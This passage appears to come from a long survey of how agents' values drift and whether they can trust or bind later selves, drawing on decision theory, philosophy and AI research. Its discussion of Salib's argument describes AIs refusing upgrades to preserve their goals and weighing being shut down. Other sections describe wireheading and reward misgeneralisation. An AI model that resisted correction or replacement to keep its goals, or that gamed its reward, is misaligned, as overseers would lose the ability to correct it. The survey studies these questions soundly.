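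The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is strictly better than carrying on without it. The machine can't prove that its own proof system is consistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so if the machine carried on with an inconsistent system, it might find a "proof" in favour of the best possible policy and adopt that policy by luck. Fallenstein and Soares argue that because the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

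Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that no real agent will decide everything by proof. They still think proof is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, especially for a system that wants to be very sure of some property of its next version. They also expect similar problems in other approaches, because an attempt to avoid the obstacle with probabilities ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

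### Trusting later beliefs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a reasoner that can trust its later beliefs without proving that they will be right. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates for longer. Each probability is like the price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true. The reasoner sets these prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

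Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain in *Understanding Trust* why the standard is no stricter. By a traditional test, someone's beliefs are irrational if a bookmaker could offer her a set of bets that she would accept but that would be certain to lose her money. The test assumes that both can see every logical consequence of what they know. A bookmaker who has calculated further than she has can always take her money, so a realistic test should only require that doing so not be easy.

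The reasoner's self-trust is roughly this: for a statement φ and a probability p,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) is at least p) is at least about p

Suppose φ is the statement that a certain digit of pi, far beyond those the reasoner has calculated, is a 7. The reasoner now gives φ a probability of 0.1. It expects a day's calculation to leave it either 90 per cent sure of φ, which has a 1 in 9 chance, or sure that φ is false. The average of these future probabilities is 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.1, which matches its present probability. If it assumes that it will end up 90 per cent sure, it already gives φ a probability of about 0.9. It therefore defers in advance to its future belief about φ, even though it does not know what that belief will be.

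The word "about" helps the reasoner avoid the diagonal argument. Consider the sentence "today's probability for this sentence is below 0.5". It is true if the reasoner assigns it a probability below 0.5 and false otherwise. Over time, the reasoner's probabilities for such sentences approach 0.5, sometimes landing just above and sometimes just below, and no fast method can exploit the pattern. For the same reason, the exact theorem about self-trust blurs the threshold p slightly.

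These guarantees hold only in the long run. Demski and colleagues note that the reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything. The theorem also applies only to a reasoner whose calculations are not disturbed, so it would give Ulysses no reason to trust what he will believe while he listens to the sirens.

### Agents that leave their later choices alone

Demski and colleagues extend the question from beliefs to decisions. They say an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that agent. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is never motivated to change them. This definition of trust also applies between people and AI systems, and Demski and colleagues hope it will eventually help explain when people would be justified in trusting an AI's decisions.

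An agent can distrust its later self even though both have the same utility function. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. Once the coin lands heads, paying loses $10, so most agents would refuse. An agent that foresees this would like to force its later self to pay.

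Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the conflict. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, so it pays. Demski and colleagues prove that if such an agent chooses its whole policy at once, and its results depend only on its behavior, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent has settled every later choice in advance, so the theorem doesn't help an agent that can't predict itself.

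They therefore turn to an agent that makes one decision at a time, which may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a green and a red button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing this is its second choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to having chosen red first, red is worth 5q and green is worth 10(1 − q), so it chooses red whenever q is above two thirds. An agent like this could gain by changing itself.

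If the agent expects no such failures, Demski and colleagues show that it will leave its later choices alone. Suppose the pet-protecting agent could rewire itself so that it must send the van north if the river floods. They assume that rewiring itself is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire itself and then sending the van north anyway. That is one combination of a present action and a response to the flood, so it can't be worth more than the best such combination. The agent also knows that its later self will choose by the same rule, and expects that choice to be at least as good as any response it could fix now. So it has nothing to gain by forcing the choice, even though it doesn't know which way the van will go.

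The proof relies on two strong assumptions. Each modification can change only one response, and the agent must rate its later self's choice as highly as it would if it had already worked out the best one. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They admit that this assumption almost breaks the rule against predicting the successor, and they describe their results as sketches. They hope to replace it with something like logical induction, but have not yet found a theorem that does so. One obstacle is that an updateless agent defers to its earliest beliefs, which are the worst ones a logical inductor has.

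They also expect any realistic theorem to keep some limits on self-modification, particularly for agents that learn. An agent can learn from a temporary change by seeing how it turns out. It can't learn this way whether a permanent change was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

### When the successor values something else

All these results compare the agent and its successor by one utility function. In Fallenstein and Soares's proof, the value the agent places on building a successor must equal the average value the successor will place on its own actions. This condition fails if the agent cares about dogs and the successor cares only about cats. The successor may reason perfectly and prove that each of its actions is good by its own standard, but the agent learns nothing from this about what will happen to the dogs. Likewise, a logical inductor can trust its later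 self about how many dogs a plan will save, even if the two selves disagree about whether the dogs are worth saving.

In Demski and colleagues' model, memory is part of what the agent observes, and a modification changes how the agent responds but not its utility function. Years of barking dogs and angry neighbours can change what the agent does, but they can't make it care less about dogs. The theorems therefore support trust in a successor that knows more or reasons better, but they don't show what an agent should expect of a successor whose values have changed.

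General reasoning could still help with changes of value if the agent knew some limit on them. Suppose the agent values a healthy dog at 1 and a quiet evening at 0.4. If it could show that no experience will lower the value of a healthy dog below 0.5 or raise that of a quiet evening above 0.4, it could be sure that its later self would never give up a dog's health for a quiet evening. It wouldn't need to know what it will experience or where within those limits its values will end up. It would need both limits, because experience might otherwise make a quiet evening worth more to it than a healthy dog. The theorems about proof and self-trust don't supply such limits, so the agent would have to find them by examining how it learns.

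## Choosing before an experience that may change one's values

The theorems about self-trust don't cover an agent whose later self will want something else. Economists and philosophers have studied this case in people. Moving abroad, having a child or sitting down at a poker table may change what a person wants, and the person has to decide beforehand whether to go ahead.

### Planners who disobey themselves

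The economist R. H. Strotz argued in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) that someone who makes the best plan for using up a fixed stock of goods generally won't stick to it if she is free to reconsider, even if nothing unexpected happens.

Suppose a hiker has 110 grams of chocolate for three days, and her satisfaction each day is the logarithm of the amount she eats. She discounts as the saver did, giving today a weight of 1, tomorrow 1/2 and the day after 1/3. Her best plan is to eat the chocolate in the same proportions, which means 60, 30 and 20 grams. After the first day she has 50 grams left. The second day now has a weight of 1 and the third 1/2, so she eats about 33 grams and leaves about 17 for the third day.

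Strotz proved that if a planner's discounting depends only on the length of the wait, she is sure to keep to her plan only if she discounts at a constant rate. For example, if she gives the current day a weight of 1, the next day 1/2 and the day after that 1/4, the second day of her plan counts twice as much as the third, whether she looks at them from the first day or the second.

A planner who doesn't notice that her preferences will change keeps making plans and breaking them, and economists call her choices naive. One who does notice may restrain her later self, as Ulysses did. Strotz did this by choosing to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. A planner who can't restrain her later self can still look for the best plan among those she will actually follow, which economists call sophisticated choice.

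Predicting her later choices doesn't always change what the hiker does first. If she knows she will eat two thirds of whatever is left after the first day, her best portion for the first day is still 60 grams. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives two sufficient conditions for naive and sophisticated choice to agree on a plan that someone with unchanging tastes could also have chosen. Under those conditions, a planner benefits from predicting her later choices only if she can also restrain them.

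In other cases, foresight changes the choice. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes someone who would like to spend five minutes on social media, but would rather not log on at all than spend thirty. Once he has logged on, he will want to stay for thirty. He will log on and stay if he chooses naively, but won't log on if he chooses with foresight. He can have his five minutes only if he restrains himself in advance, for example by installing an app that logs him off.

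Peter Hammond's *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976) contains a similar case. A potential addict would most like to try a drug and then stop, but once he has tried it, he will want to continue. His preferences change because of what he does, whereas the hiker's change merely with time. Hammond treats both kinds of change together because the difficulty in each is that preferences reverse between the plan and the act.

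Pettigrew also considers resolute choice, in which a person adopts the plan she now thinks best and follows it whatever she comes to want. This would solve the problem of social media. But someone who made such a plan for her whole life could never act on a new preference, and Pettigrew sees no clear reason why her earlier self should have so much authority. Resolute choice would keep an agent's behaviour stable even if its values changed.

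Strotz noticed a similar gap between values and behaviour. He supposed that most people are born discounting the future unevenly and learn thrift from their parents and social pressure. This training changes some people's tastes, while others only learn to act as if their tastes had changed, and they occasionally lapse.

The hiker and the addict can both know exactly what they will want. Strotz did not model uncertainty, but he thought uncertainty explained why people don't restrain themselves more often. People who are unsure of their future tastes will also give something up to keep their options open.

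### What a change of mind can cost

The argument for drift concludes that an agent's values will change incoherently. A money pump gives "incoherently" a definite meaning. It is a series of trades that leaves someone with what she started with but less money. Suppose a woman has a ticket for concert A on Saturday. On Monday she comes to prefer concert B, which is on the same evening, and pays a dollar to swap. On Tuesday she prefers A again and pays a dollar to swap back. She repeats the two swaps on Wednesday and Thursday, which leaves her with her original ticket and $4 less. She had a sensible ranking every day, unlike Alex, whose preferences were cyclic.

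Each swap gave her the ticket she preferred at the time, at a price she was willing to pay. Yet on every day of the week, whatever her taste, she would rather have had ticket A and the $4 than ticket A alone, so the series of swaps was a mistake by every standard she ever held. This is a much stronger criticism than that her tastes changed, and it depends on her getting nothing from a ticket until Saturday. If she had paid a dollar to change a hired bicycle for a canoe one day and another to change it back the next, each dollar would have bought a day's enjoyment, and her changing tastes would have cost her money without being irrational.

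A lasting change can cause the same kind of loss if later efforts undo earlier ones. Pettigrew mentions the playwright Alan Bennett, who called the move some people make from left to right as they age a "dreary safari". Suppose a woman gives $100 to a left-wing campaign at twenty and $100 to a right-wing one at sixty, and the two gifts cancel out. Both her younger and her older self would have preferred her to keep the $200. But if she had spent the first $100 on piano lessons and still enjoyed playing at sixty, her change in politics would not have wasted that money. An agent's values can therefore change greatly without making the agent incoherent in this sense.

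The ticket holder could protect herself without predicting her tastes. If she knows only that they are unstable, she can wait until Saturday and swap at most once.

### Keeping options open

David Kreps studied the value of waiting in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). A person first chooses a menu, and later chooses one option from it. Kreps assumed that she never prefers a menu with fewer options. He also assumed that if adding certain options to a menu is worth nothing to her, adding them to a longer version of that menu is worth nothing either. He proved that she then chooses as if she had a list of tastes she might later have, and valued each menu by

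V(menu) = sum over possible later tastes s of the highest U(x, s) for any option x on the menu

where U(x, s) is the value of option x if her taste turns out to be s, and also reflects how much weight she gives to that taste.

For example, suppose someone has to arrange next year's housing now. If she comes to prefer the city, living there will be worth 10 to her and living in the country 4. If she comes to prefer the country, these numbers are reversed. If both tastes are equally likely, a fixed lease in either place is worth 7 on average. A lease that lets her choose later is worth 10, so she should be willing to pay up to 3 extra for it. If it costs 1 extra, it is her best choice whenever the chance that she will prefer the city is between one sixth and five sixths, so she needs to know very little about her later tastes.

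However, this calculation values each home by the taste she will have when she lives in it. Under current-utility evaluation, an extra option can do harm. Suppose the pet-protecting agent could keep the power to close its shelter next year. It should keep that power if it expects to learn more about what animals need, but give it up if it expects to care less about them. Without some idea of which change to expect, it can't tell whether to keep the power.

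### Deferring to later beliefs and desires

Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction about trusting one's later beliefs. In *Belief and the Will* (1984), Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, which requires a rational person to defer to what she will later believe:

P_now(A, given that P_later(A) = r) = r

Van Fraassen's reflection principle says that if you learn you will later hold a certain degree of belief in a claim, you should hold that degree of belief now. He argued that someone who violates the principle will accept a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. Critics replied that nobody should defer to beliefs she will hold when drunk, or after forgetting what she now knows. Logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to logical claims and revise them over time, satisfy an approximate version of the principle.

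Frank Arntzenius discusses an analogue for desires in *No Regrets* (2008). Roughly, an agent's current desires should match the average of the desires it expects to have later. Suppose the pet-protecting agent will test a new feed tomorrow and thinks the test is equally likely to show that the feed saves 40 animals or 80. It should value the feed at 60 animals today. If it valued the feed at 75, it might accept a trade today that it could expect to regret.

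This reasoning works because the agent expects to learn something while its values stay the same. It doesn't show that an agent should defer to values it will acquire in other ways. A young left-winger who expects to move to the right needn't do so today. She has a reason to defer to her later views if she will adopt them because she has learned how economies work, but much less reason if she will adopt them only because she has grown richer.

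Checking the principle also won't alert the agent to value changes whose direction it can't predict. Suppose the agent values a healthy dog at 1, and experience is equally likely to raise this to 1.5 or lower it to 0.5. The average is still 1, so the agent satisfies the principle. But by its present values it may have a lot to lose, because it may neglect the dogs if it comes to care less about them.

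### Not knowing what one will value

L. A. Paul argues that a person cannot forecast at all what her values will be after some experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time. A person can learn what this is like only by falling in love, which makes the experience epistemically transformative. It also tends to change her core preferences and plans, which makes it personally transformative. Paul calls an experience transformative if it is both.

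In *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014), Pettigrew gives the example of someone who has never eaten Vegemite. She doesn't know what it tastes like, and may not be able to say how much eating it would be worth to her. If she can't, she lacks one of the numbers she needs to calculate an expected utility. Pettigrew calls this the Utility Ignorance Objection to standard decision theory. In *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014), he turns to experiences that change the utility function itself, which may happen even if the person learns nothing new.

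Becoming a parent may change a person's values in ways she cannot predict. Paul, in *The Transformative Experience*, describes a big decision as one in which a person's current self tries to maximize utility for her future self. In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that surveys of parents don't solve the problem, because averages are too coarse to show how a particular person will find parenthood. Paul also thinks that a choice based on surveys would not be authentic, because the person could not imagine the life she was choosing. She suggests that people instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life, and the preferences that come with it, will be like.

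Pettigrew replies that a person who doesn't know her later utilities can assign probabilities to them, as she does to anything else she is unsure of. Suppose a childless life is worth 50 to her. Based on what parents similar to her report, she gives parenthood a 20 per cent chance of being worth 20, a 50 per cent chance of being worth 60 and a 30 per cent chance of being worth 90. Its expected utility is

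0.2 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 90 = 61

so she should have a child.

This reply answers the charge that she can't calculate at all, but she may not be able to trust the result, because people often forecast their own changes badly. Scale is also a problem. Yoaav Isaacs (2020) objects that one can't simply average the utilities of different people, since doubling all of someone's utilities leaves her choices the same. The same problem arises between a person's present and later selves if their values differ.

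Sometimes the unknown part of a decision is too small to change the outcome. Suppose what parenthood feels like accounts for 25 per cent of someone's decision. The considerations she already understands, such as her partner's wishes and her finances, account for the other 75 per cent, with 55 in favour of a child and 20 against. Even if the feeling counted entirely against having a child, she would still favour it by 55 to 45. Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli (2018) asked people how much they cared about such considerations, and found that the weights would often let them decide without knowing what parenthood feels like. Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021) suspect that people gave the feeling too little weight because they found it hard to evaluate. If so, the survey doesn't show how much the feeling should count.

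### Which self's values should count

Even with reliable probabilities, a person would have to decide which of her selves' utilities to use. Pettigrew describes someone who has close friends, helps run an evening club for cognitively disabled adults, and is deciding whether to adopt a child. She prefers her present life, but knows that she would prefer being a parent if she adopted.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) suggested that she ask which of these preferences she would prefer to have. Pettigrew objects that the answer may change too, since as a parent she would probably be glad to have a parent's preferences. He would rather treat a person's successive selves as a group. Strotz had already described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". In Pettigrew's version, the deciding self uses a weighted average of all the selves' utilities.

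Suppose she now rates her present life at 70 and parenthood at 40, and would rate parenthood at 90 if she adopted. For simplicity, suppose also that her past selves have no weight and that her values won't change if she doesn't adopt. If her later self has weight w, adopting is worth 40(1 − w) + 90w, or 40 + 50w. Not adopting is worth 70, so she should adopt if w is above 0.6.

A weight of zero gives current-utility evaluation, while a weight of 1 makes her like the hedonistic chess agent that replaced its goal with one it could always satisfy. Intermediate weights can also lead to strange choices. If w is 0.7, she should refuse a pill that leaves her life unchanged but makes her rate it at 60. Yet she should take a pill that gives her a life she now rates at 10 and makes her rate it at 100, because that life is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 100 = 73, more than the 70 she gives her present life.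 To avoid this, she would have to give some later selves less weight than others, perhaps depending on how they acquired their values.

### Exploring without forecasting new values

An agent that uses current-utility evaluation, as the ideal agent in Everitt and colleagues' theorem does, needs to know less about its future than Paul's argument suggests. Suppose staying put is worth 60 to the agent. Exploring is worth 100 if its values survive and 20 if they change, all judged by its present values. If p is the chance that they change,

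EU(explore) = 100(1 − p) + 20p = 100 − 80p

This is more than 60 when p is below one half.

As with the pet-protecting agent's upgrade, the agent needs to estimate how likely its values are to change and how much it would lose if they did, but it doesn't need to predict the new values. The figure of 20 is an average over everything it might come to want. Similarly, an insurer needs to know how often houses burn and what a fire usually costs, but not which house will burn next. The estimates can also be rough. If the agent knows only that p is between 0.1 and 0.3, it should still explore.

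How much the agent would lose if its values changed matters as much as how likely the change is. If a future with changed values would be worth −100, the agent should explore only when p is below 0.2. If it can limit what a changed self could do, so that the future would still be worth 50, it should explore whenever p is below 0.8. An agent that can't make the change less likely may still be able to make exploring worthwhile by limiting the damage.

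Paul's argument still has some force here, because estimating the loss means knowing something about the new values. An agent that had no idea whether it would come to prefer cats to dogs or come to hate all animals would struggle to estimate the loss at 20. It could get a rough figure from what happened to similar agents after similar experiences, but no such record exists for a wholly new experience.

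If the agent has no estimate of p, it might treat change and survival as equally likely, but then staying and exploring are both worth 60. The method also depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. If it gives equal chances to survival, a slight change and a great change, p is two thirds and it should stay. Alternatively, it could minimize its greatest possible regret. But that regret is 40 whether it stays and its values would have survived, or explores and they change, so this rule doesn't decide the matter either.

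The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a theory of choice for people whose probabilities or utilities are indeterminate. Such a person first discards any option that isn't best under any of the numbers they consider possible. Among the remaining options, they may choose the one whose worst outcome is least bad. If p could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, exploring is worth between 36 and 84. Neither exploring nor staying put is discarded, since each is best for some values of p. The agent then stays put, because the worst outcome of exploring is 20, which is lower than the worst outcome of staying put.

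This makes it reasonable to avoid an unfamiliar experience, but it may also lead the agent to refuse very promising ones. An agent with no estimates and no rule for acting without them would choose its experiences arbitrarily. The argument for drift is most convincing for such an agent.

### Declining to improve

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI able to improve itself would choose not to if it could not ensure that the improved version kept its goals. If he is right, an agent that cannot predict how a change will affect its values will keep them by refusing the change. The fourth premise of the argument for drift would then support the opposite conclusion.

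Salib argues that the usual reasons for people to fear a highly capable AI with different goals also apply to a less capable AI facing a more capable one, including its own successor. Copying the older AI's goal into the successor may not help. Suppose an AI values only the paperclips it makes itself. A successor with a copy of this goal will value only the paperclips the successor makes, and the two will compete for metal.

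The AI could instead train its successor with the same reward function, the formula that scored its own behaviour during training. But a system may learn to value something that merely accompanied the reward. An AI that earned rewards by bending wire into paperclips may come to value bending. Its successor might earn more by casting paperclips, and come to value casting. It would then score higher on the reward function while failing to share the first AI's values. As evidence that such mistakes happen, Salib cites a program that learned to collect keys and open chests with them. During training there were always more chests than keys. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

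Whether an AI would decline to improve itself depends on when it acquires three abilities: recognizing the risk, improving itself, and keeping its goals in an improved version. Salib expects them to arrive in that order. An AI needs to understand the risk before it can improve itself deliberately, and there are many more ways to build a capable successor than one that also has the right goals. He therefore predicts that AIs of roughly human ability will stop improving themselves until they have the third ability. The prediction is about what AIs would choose, so progress by human developers wouldn't refute it.

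Salib allows for exceptions. An AI would still improve itself if it didn't recognize the risk or if it knew how to preserve its goals. Competition might force AIs to improve against their wishes, although Salib thinks they may cooperate better than people do, perhaps by showing each other their code. An AI could also run on faster hardware at relatively low risk, but a much faster mind would face different opportunities and might develop different priorities.

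The argument gives an AI a reason to hesitate but doesn't show that it would always refuse. In the exploration example, the agent should accept a 40 per cent chance of losing its values. An AI that refused every risk would be unable to act. Salib also assumes that the AI uses current-utility evaluation, whereas a hedonistic agent would have no reason to fear a change in its values.

Staying the same may also be worse for an agent than it looks. Salib notes that people are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones. An AI that expects this has less reason to decline to explore. If the expectation lowers the value of staying the same from 60 to 30, the agent should explore as long as p is below seven eighths.

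Human behavior is a difficulty for the argument. People have the same reasons to fear more capable AI, yet they keep building it. Salib suggests that this may be because of an arms race, but some developers may think the risk is worth taking, and an AI might think so too. People also pursue education knowing that it may change their goals, and many are glad of the change afterwards. Their later approval is weak evidence that the change was good, since people tend to approve of the values they currently hold. It is stronger evidence if they wanted from the start to become better judges of what to value.

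An agent that learns can decline an upgrade, but it cannot decline all experience. The pet-protecting agent has to observe animals to know which are sick, and each observation may affect the concepts or values it uses next. If it stops observing them to protect its values, it will leave sick animals untreated, which is a certain loss by those same values. Isolation may also fail to preserve its values. A person who avoids new people and books for ten years in order to stay the same may find that solitude has changed her.

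Abstention works best for changes an agent can see coming and refuse, such as an upgrade, a drug or a move abroad. An agent rarely has such a separate choice in ordinary learning, so whether its values last depends on how it lets experience affect them.

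## Goal systems that are built to learn

An agent that has to learn can't refuse every experience that might change its goals, so its designers must decide how experience may affect those goals. They can write the goal by hand and forbid any change to it, let new goals develop from old ones, or give the agent a rule for learning what its goal should be. Each design protects the agent from some kinds of change and exposes it to others.

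### Fixed goals and goals that spread

Herd and colleagues sort goal change into four kinds. In motivation drift, the agent's preferences change. In representation drift, its concepts change, as when "pets" came to include cows. The other two kinds are forms of wireheading, in which an agent deliberately makes its goals easier to satisfy. It can rewrite its motivation, as the hedonistic chess agent described by Everitt and colleagues did, or keep its motivation and change what it perceives. For example, an agent that values fluffy bunnies might simulate them instead of looking after real ones.

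Herd and colleagues trace motivation drift in people to the way the brain learns from reward. Something that regularly predicts a reward becomes rewarding itself, which is how people learn to pursue money. Suppose the pet-protecting agent learns in the same way. Clean kennels usually mean healthy dogs, so it comes to value clean kennels, and one day it turns away a muddy stray to keep the floor clean. A designer can prevent this by hard-wiring the goal. The agent then has to work out each time whether cleaning the kennels would make the dogs healthier, and it never comes to value clean kennels for their own sake.

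An agent with a hard-wired goal still has to interpret it, and the agent's concepts keep changing. Suppose a designer tells an agent to make as much diamond as possible, and defines diamond as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. Even with this unusually simple goal, the agent may learn a deeper physics of quarks and match the definition to the wrong thing. Human happiness has no physical definition to start from. An agent that begins by making people happy in ordinary ways might decide, as it learns more, that it can make them happier by forcibly giving them heroin.

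Goals that spread by association may survive such changes better. Herd and colleagues borrow the example of a Christian who loses her faith but still believes in helping the poor, and finds a new justification for it. They suggest that she had come to value helping for its own sake through its association with her religious goals. The agent that wanted to keep the spirits of animals at peace had no usable goal once it stopped believing in spirits. If it had also come to value calm, well-fed animals, it would have kept feeding them.

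Herd and colleagues conclude that the remedy for each kind of drift makes the other kind worse. Fixing goals by hand stops motivation drift and makes wireheading less likely, but risks catastrophic representation drift. Letting value spread greatly reduces representation drift, but allows motivation drift and both kinds of wireheading. Fixed goals also take a lot of computation, because the agent has to predict the consequences of everything it considers, including which lines of thought to follow. They suggest a compromise in which the agent lets learned associations guide its thoughts but makes a full prediction before it acts, and especially before it edits its own goals.

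Their account of the former Christian is a hypothesis, and it depends on her attachment outlasting the belief that produced it. In the simplest models of learning, a cue loses its value once the reward stops. If her attachment to helping the poor shrank by 10 per cent each time she helped without feeling closer to heaven, it would fall below half its strength after seven occasions. It would last only if something else sustained it, such as the gratitude of the people she helped. Association might equally preserve values not worth keeping, such as her dislike of a rival church.

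### Translating a goal into a new model of the world

A designer who fixes an agent's goal could also fix a rule for translating it into new models of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers an agent that replaces its ontology, the set of states and objects in its model of the world. If its goal is not well defined in the new ontology, the agent faces an ontological crisis and can't plan until it resolves the crisis. Defining the goal in terms of what the agent's sensors report would avoid this, since the possible reports stay the same. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about the world, and an agent whose goal concerns only a signal may tamper with the signal.

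His method builds a map, φ, from the new model to the old one. For each new state, φ gives the probabilities of the old states it might correspond to. The agent then values a new state s by

U_new(s) = sum over old states o of φ(o, given s) × U_old(o)

To find φ, the agent also builds a map in the other direction and adjusts both maps until either model can be used in place of the other. The agent translates a new state into the old model, uses that model to predict an action's effect, and translates the result back. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. After translation, the two models should also make matching predictions about what the agent will observe.

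De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second cell with the old second and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third. Under the new utility function, the right-hand end is worth 1 and every other cell is worth 0, which is what most people would expect.

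Other goals are harder to translate. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the same map would give the new fourth cell a value of 1 and the middle cell a value of about 0.5. The translation rule produced that difference, and nothing in the agent's old values implied it. The method also relies only on how states behave, so it can't distinguish two side rooms that look alike and lead to the same place, even if the agent wanted to be in one of them.

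De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. His program also settled on different maps from different starting points, so an agent's new goal might depend on where its search began. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) later gave a stricter definition, which counts a linear function as a translation between ontologies only if it turns one description into the other exactly. An agent that used to count dogs and now counts puppies and adults separately can recover the old number by adding the two. But an agent that used to count spirits at peace and has stopped believing in spirits can't recover that number by adding its new counts.

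An agent with a translation rule doesn't have to predict its discoveries to keep its goal. De Blanc imagines a programmer who specifies a utility function for one model and has it translated to a family of other models before anyone turns the agent on. The agent could then cope with any discovery within that family, but a discovery outside it would leave the agent with the same problem as before.

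### Derived goals that outlive their purpose

Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, doubts that any designer can keep an intelligent system to its initial goals. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), he debated the question by letter with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, which studied AI safety. Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. An adaptive system's goals change with its experience, so he thinks that making it safe depends mostly on educating it well, and that even a good education can't guarantee safety.

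In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang explains how the goals change. Designers or users give the system its original goals, and it derives others from these and from its beliefs. If the pet-protecting agent wants healthy dogs and believes that vaccination keeps dogs healthy, it derives the goal of vaccinating them. The derived goal raises the desirability of vaccination, which other goals may also raise or lower, and the agent pursues vaccination only if the total is high enough.

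After that, the agent treats vaccination as a goal like any other. It doesn't keep a permanent record of where the goal came from, because keeping and consulting one for every goal would take too many resources. It also may not know whether a derived goal is still useful, since other goals might depend on it. The agent might therefore keep vaccinating after the disease has disappeared, or even after the vaccine has begun to make dogs ill. Wang calls this goal alienation and considers it the source of much that people admire in themselves, such as love of music and games, which once served other ends.

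Muehlhauser replied that this is true only of instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. He cited Bostrom's argument that an agent has a reason to preserve its final goals, and added that people who know those goals can predict what a capable agent will aim at, though not exactly what it will do. Wang, who had already written that the initial goals will not always dominate an agent's decisions, closed the exchange without answering the point about final goals.

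Muehlhauser's objection works if the agent can still tell which of its goals are final. In Wang's design, the agent may have forgotten that a derived goal was only a means, and then it can't protect its original goals from that one. But even an agent with limited resources should do some checking. Suppose one derived goal in ten comes to conflict with the original goals and does 30 units of harm, and checking a goal uses resources worth 1 unit. Each check then prevents an average of 3 units of harm. Wang argues that a system that derived only goals it could prove consistent with its original ones would have no intelligence. That seems right about proof, but an agent could also look for ordinary evidence that the vaccine still works.

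Wang accepts most of the argument for drift. He holds that experience changes goals, and in his paper *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, quoted at length in the forum post *Pei Wang*, he denies that a system with limited resources can accurately know the consequences of its actions. But an agent with many goals has to balance them, and in doing so it rewards the goals that fit together and penalizes those that don't. Over time, he thinks, it may form a fairly stable set of long-term goals, much like a personality. The agent would then have stable goals without having predicted how they would change. Wang doesn't prove that this will happen, and the stable set need not include the goals the agent began with.

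### Many weak constraints

Wang also expects an agent's goals to restrain one another, so that an agent that wants more resources won't pursue them at any cost if it wants other things too. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore has proposed a motivation system that relies on this kind of restraint. As Herd and colleagues understand the proposal, many concepts each carry a little motivational value, and together they keep the system steady when any one of them changes. Loosemore asks how an AI could be too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet have motivation code that equates smiley faces with human happiness. Herd and colleagues answer that this could happen if people had coded its goals by hand, because the AI could not use its intelligence to interpret them.

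Suppose the pet-protecting agent scores each plan from −1 to 1 on 1,000 concepts, such as health, play, trust and hunger, and judges the plan by the average. If one concept changes so much that its score for a plan goes from 1 to −1, the average falls by only 0.002, whereas an agent that relied on that concept alone would reverse its judgment. If every score instead shifts at random by about 0.1, and the shifts are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the average typically moves by 0.1/√1000, or about 0.003.

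The protection depends on the shifts being independent. If the agent adopts a theory on which animals feel nothing, hundreds of its concepts may change in the same direction at once, and averaging won't help. Small shifts can also add up. After 1,000 rounds of independent shifts, the average will typically have moved by about 0.003 × √1000, or 0.1, as far as a single concept moves in one round. Many weak constraints therefore slow drift, but something else has to pull the values back to keep them near their starting point.

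An agent's priorities could change a good deal without doing much harm if it had to keep several variables within limits. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's view that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within desirable limits, rather than making one quantity as large as possible. For example, an agent at an animal shelter that had to keep the animals' weight, the noise and the shelter's debts within limits could not make up for starving animals with an unusually quiet evening. The agent would still have to protect the limits, and the concepts in which it states them, from drift.

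### Learning which goal is right

Designers may not know how to write down the goal they want. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed giving an agent many possible utility functions and a rule for deciding how likely each is to be right, given the agent's history. *Value learning*, a LessWrong reference entry, presents this as an alternative to training an agent on rewards, which it might maximize in ways that nobody wanted. The agent values an action a by

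V(a) = sum over histories h of P(h, given a) × [sum over utility functions U of P(U, given h) × U(h)]

*Value learners and wireheading* describes an agent that weighs each possible future by how likely an action makes it, and scores that future by the utility functions the agent would then think probable. Experience changes those probabilities, but the rule for updating them stays fixed. The agent can therefore endorse what it will learn before it knows what that is.

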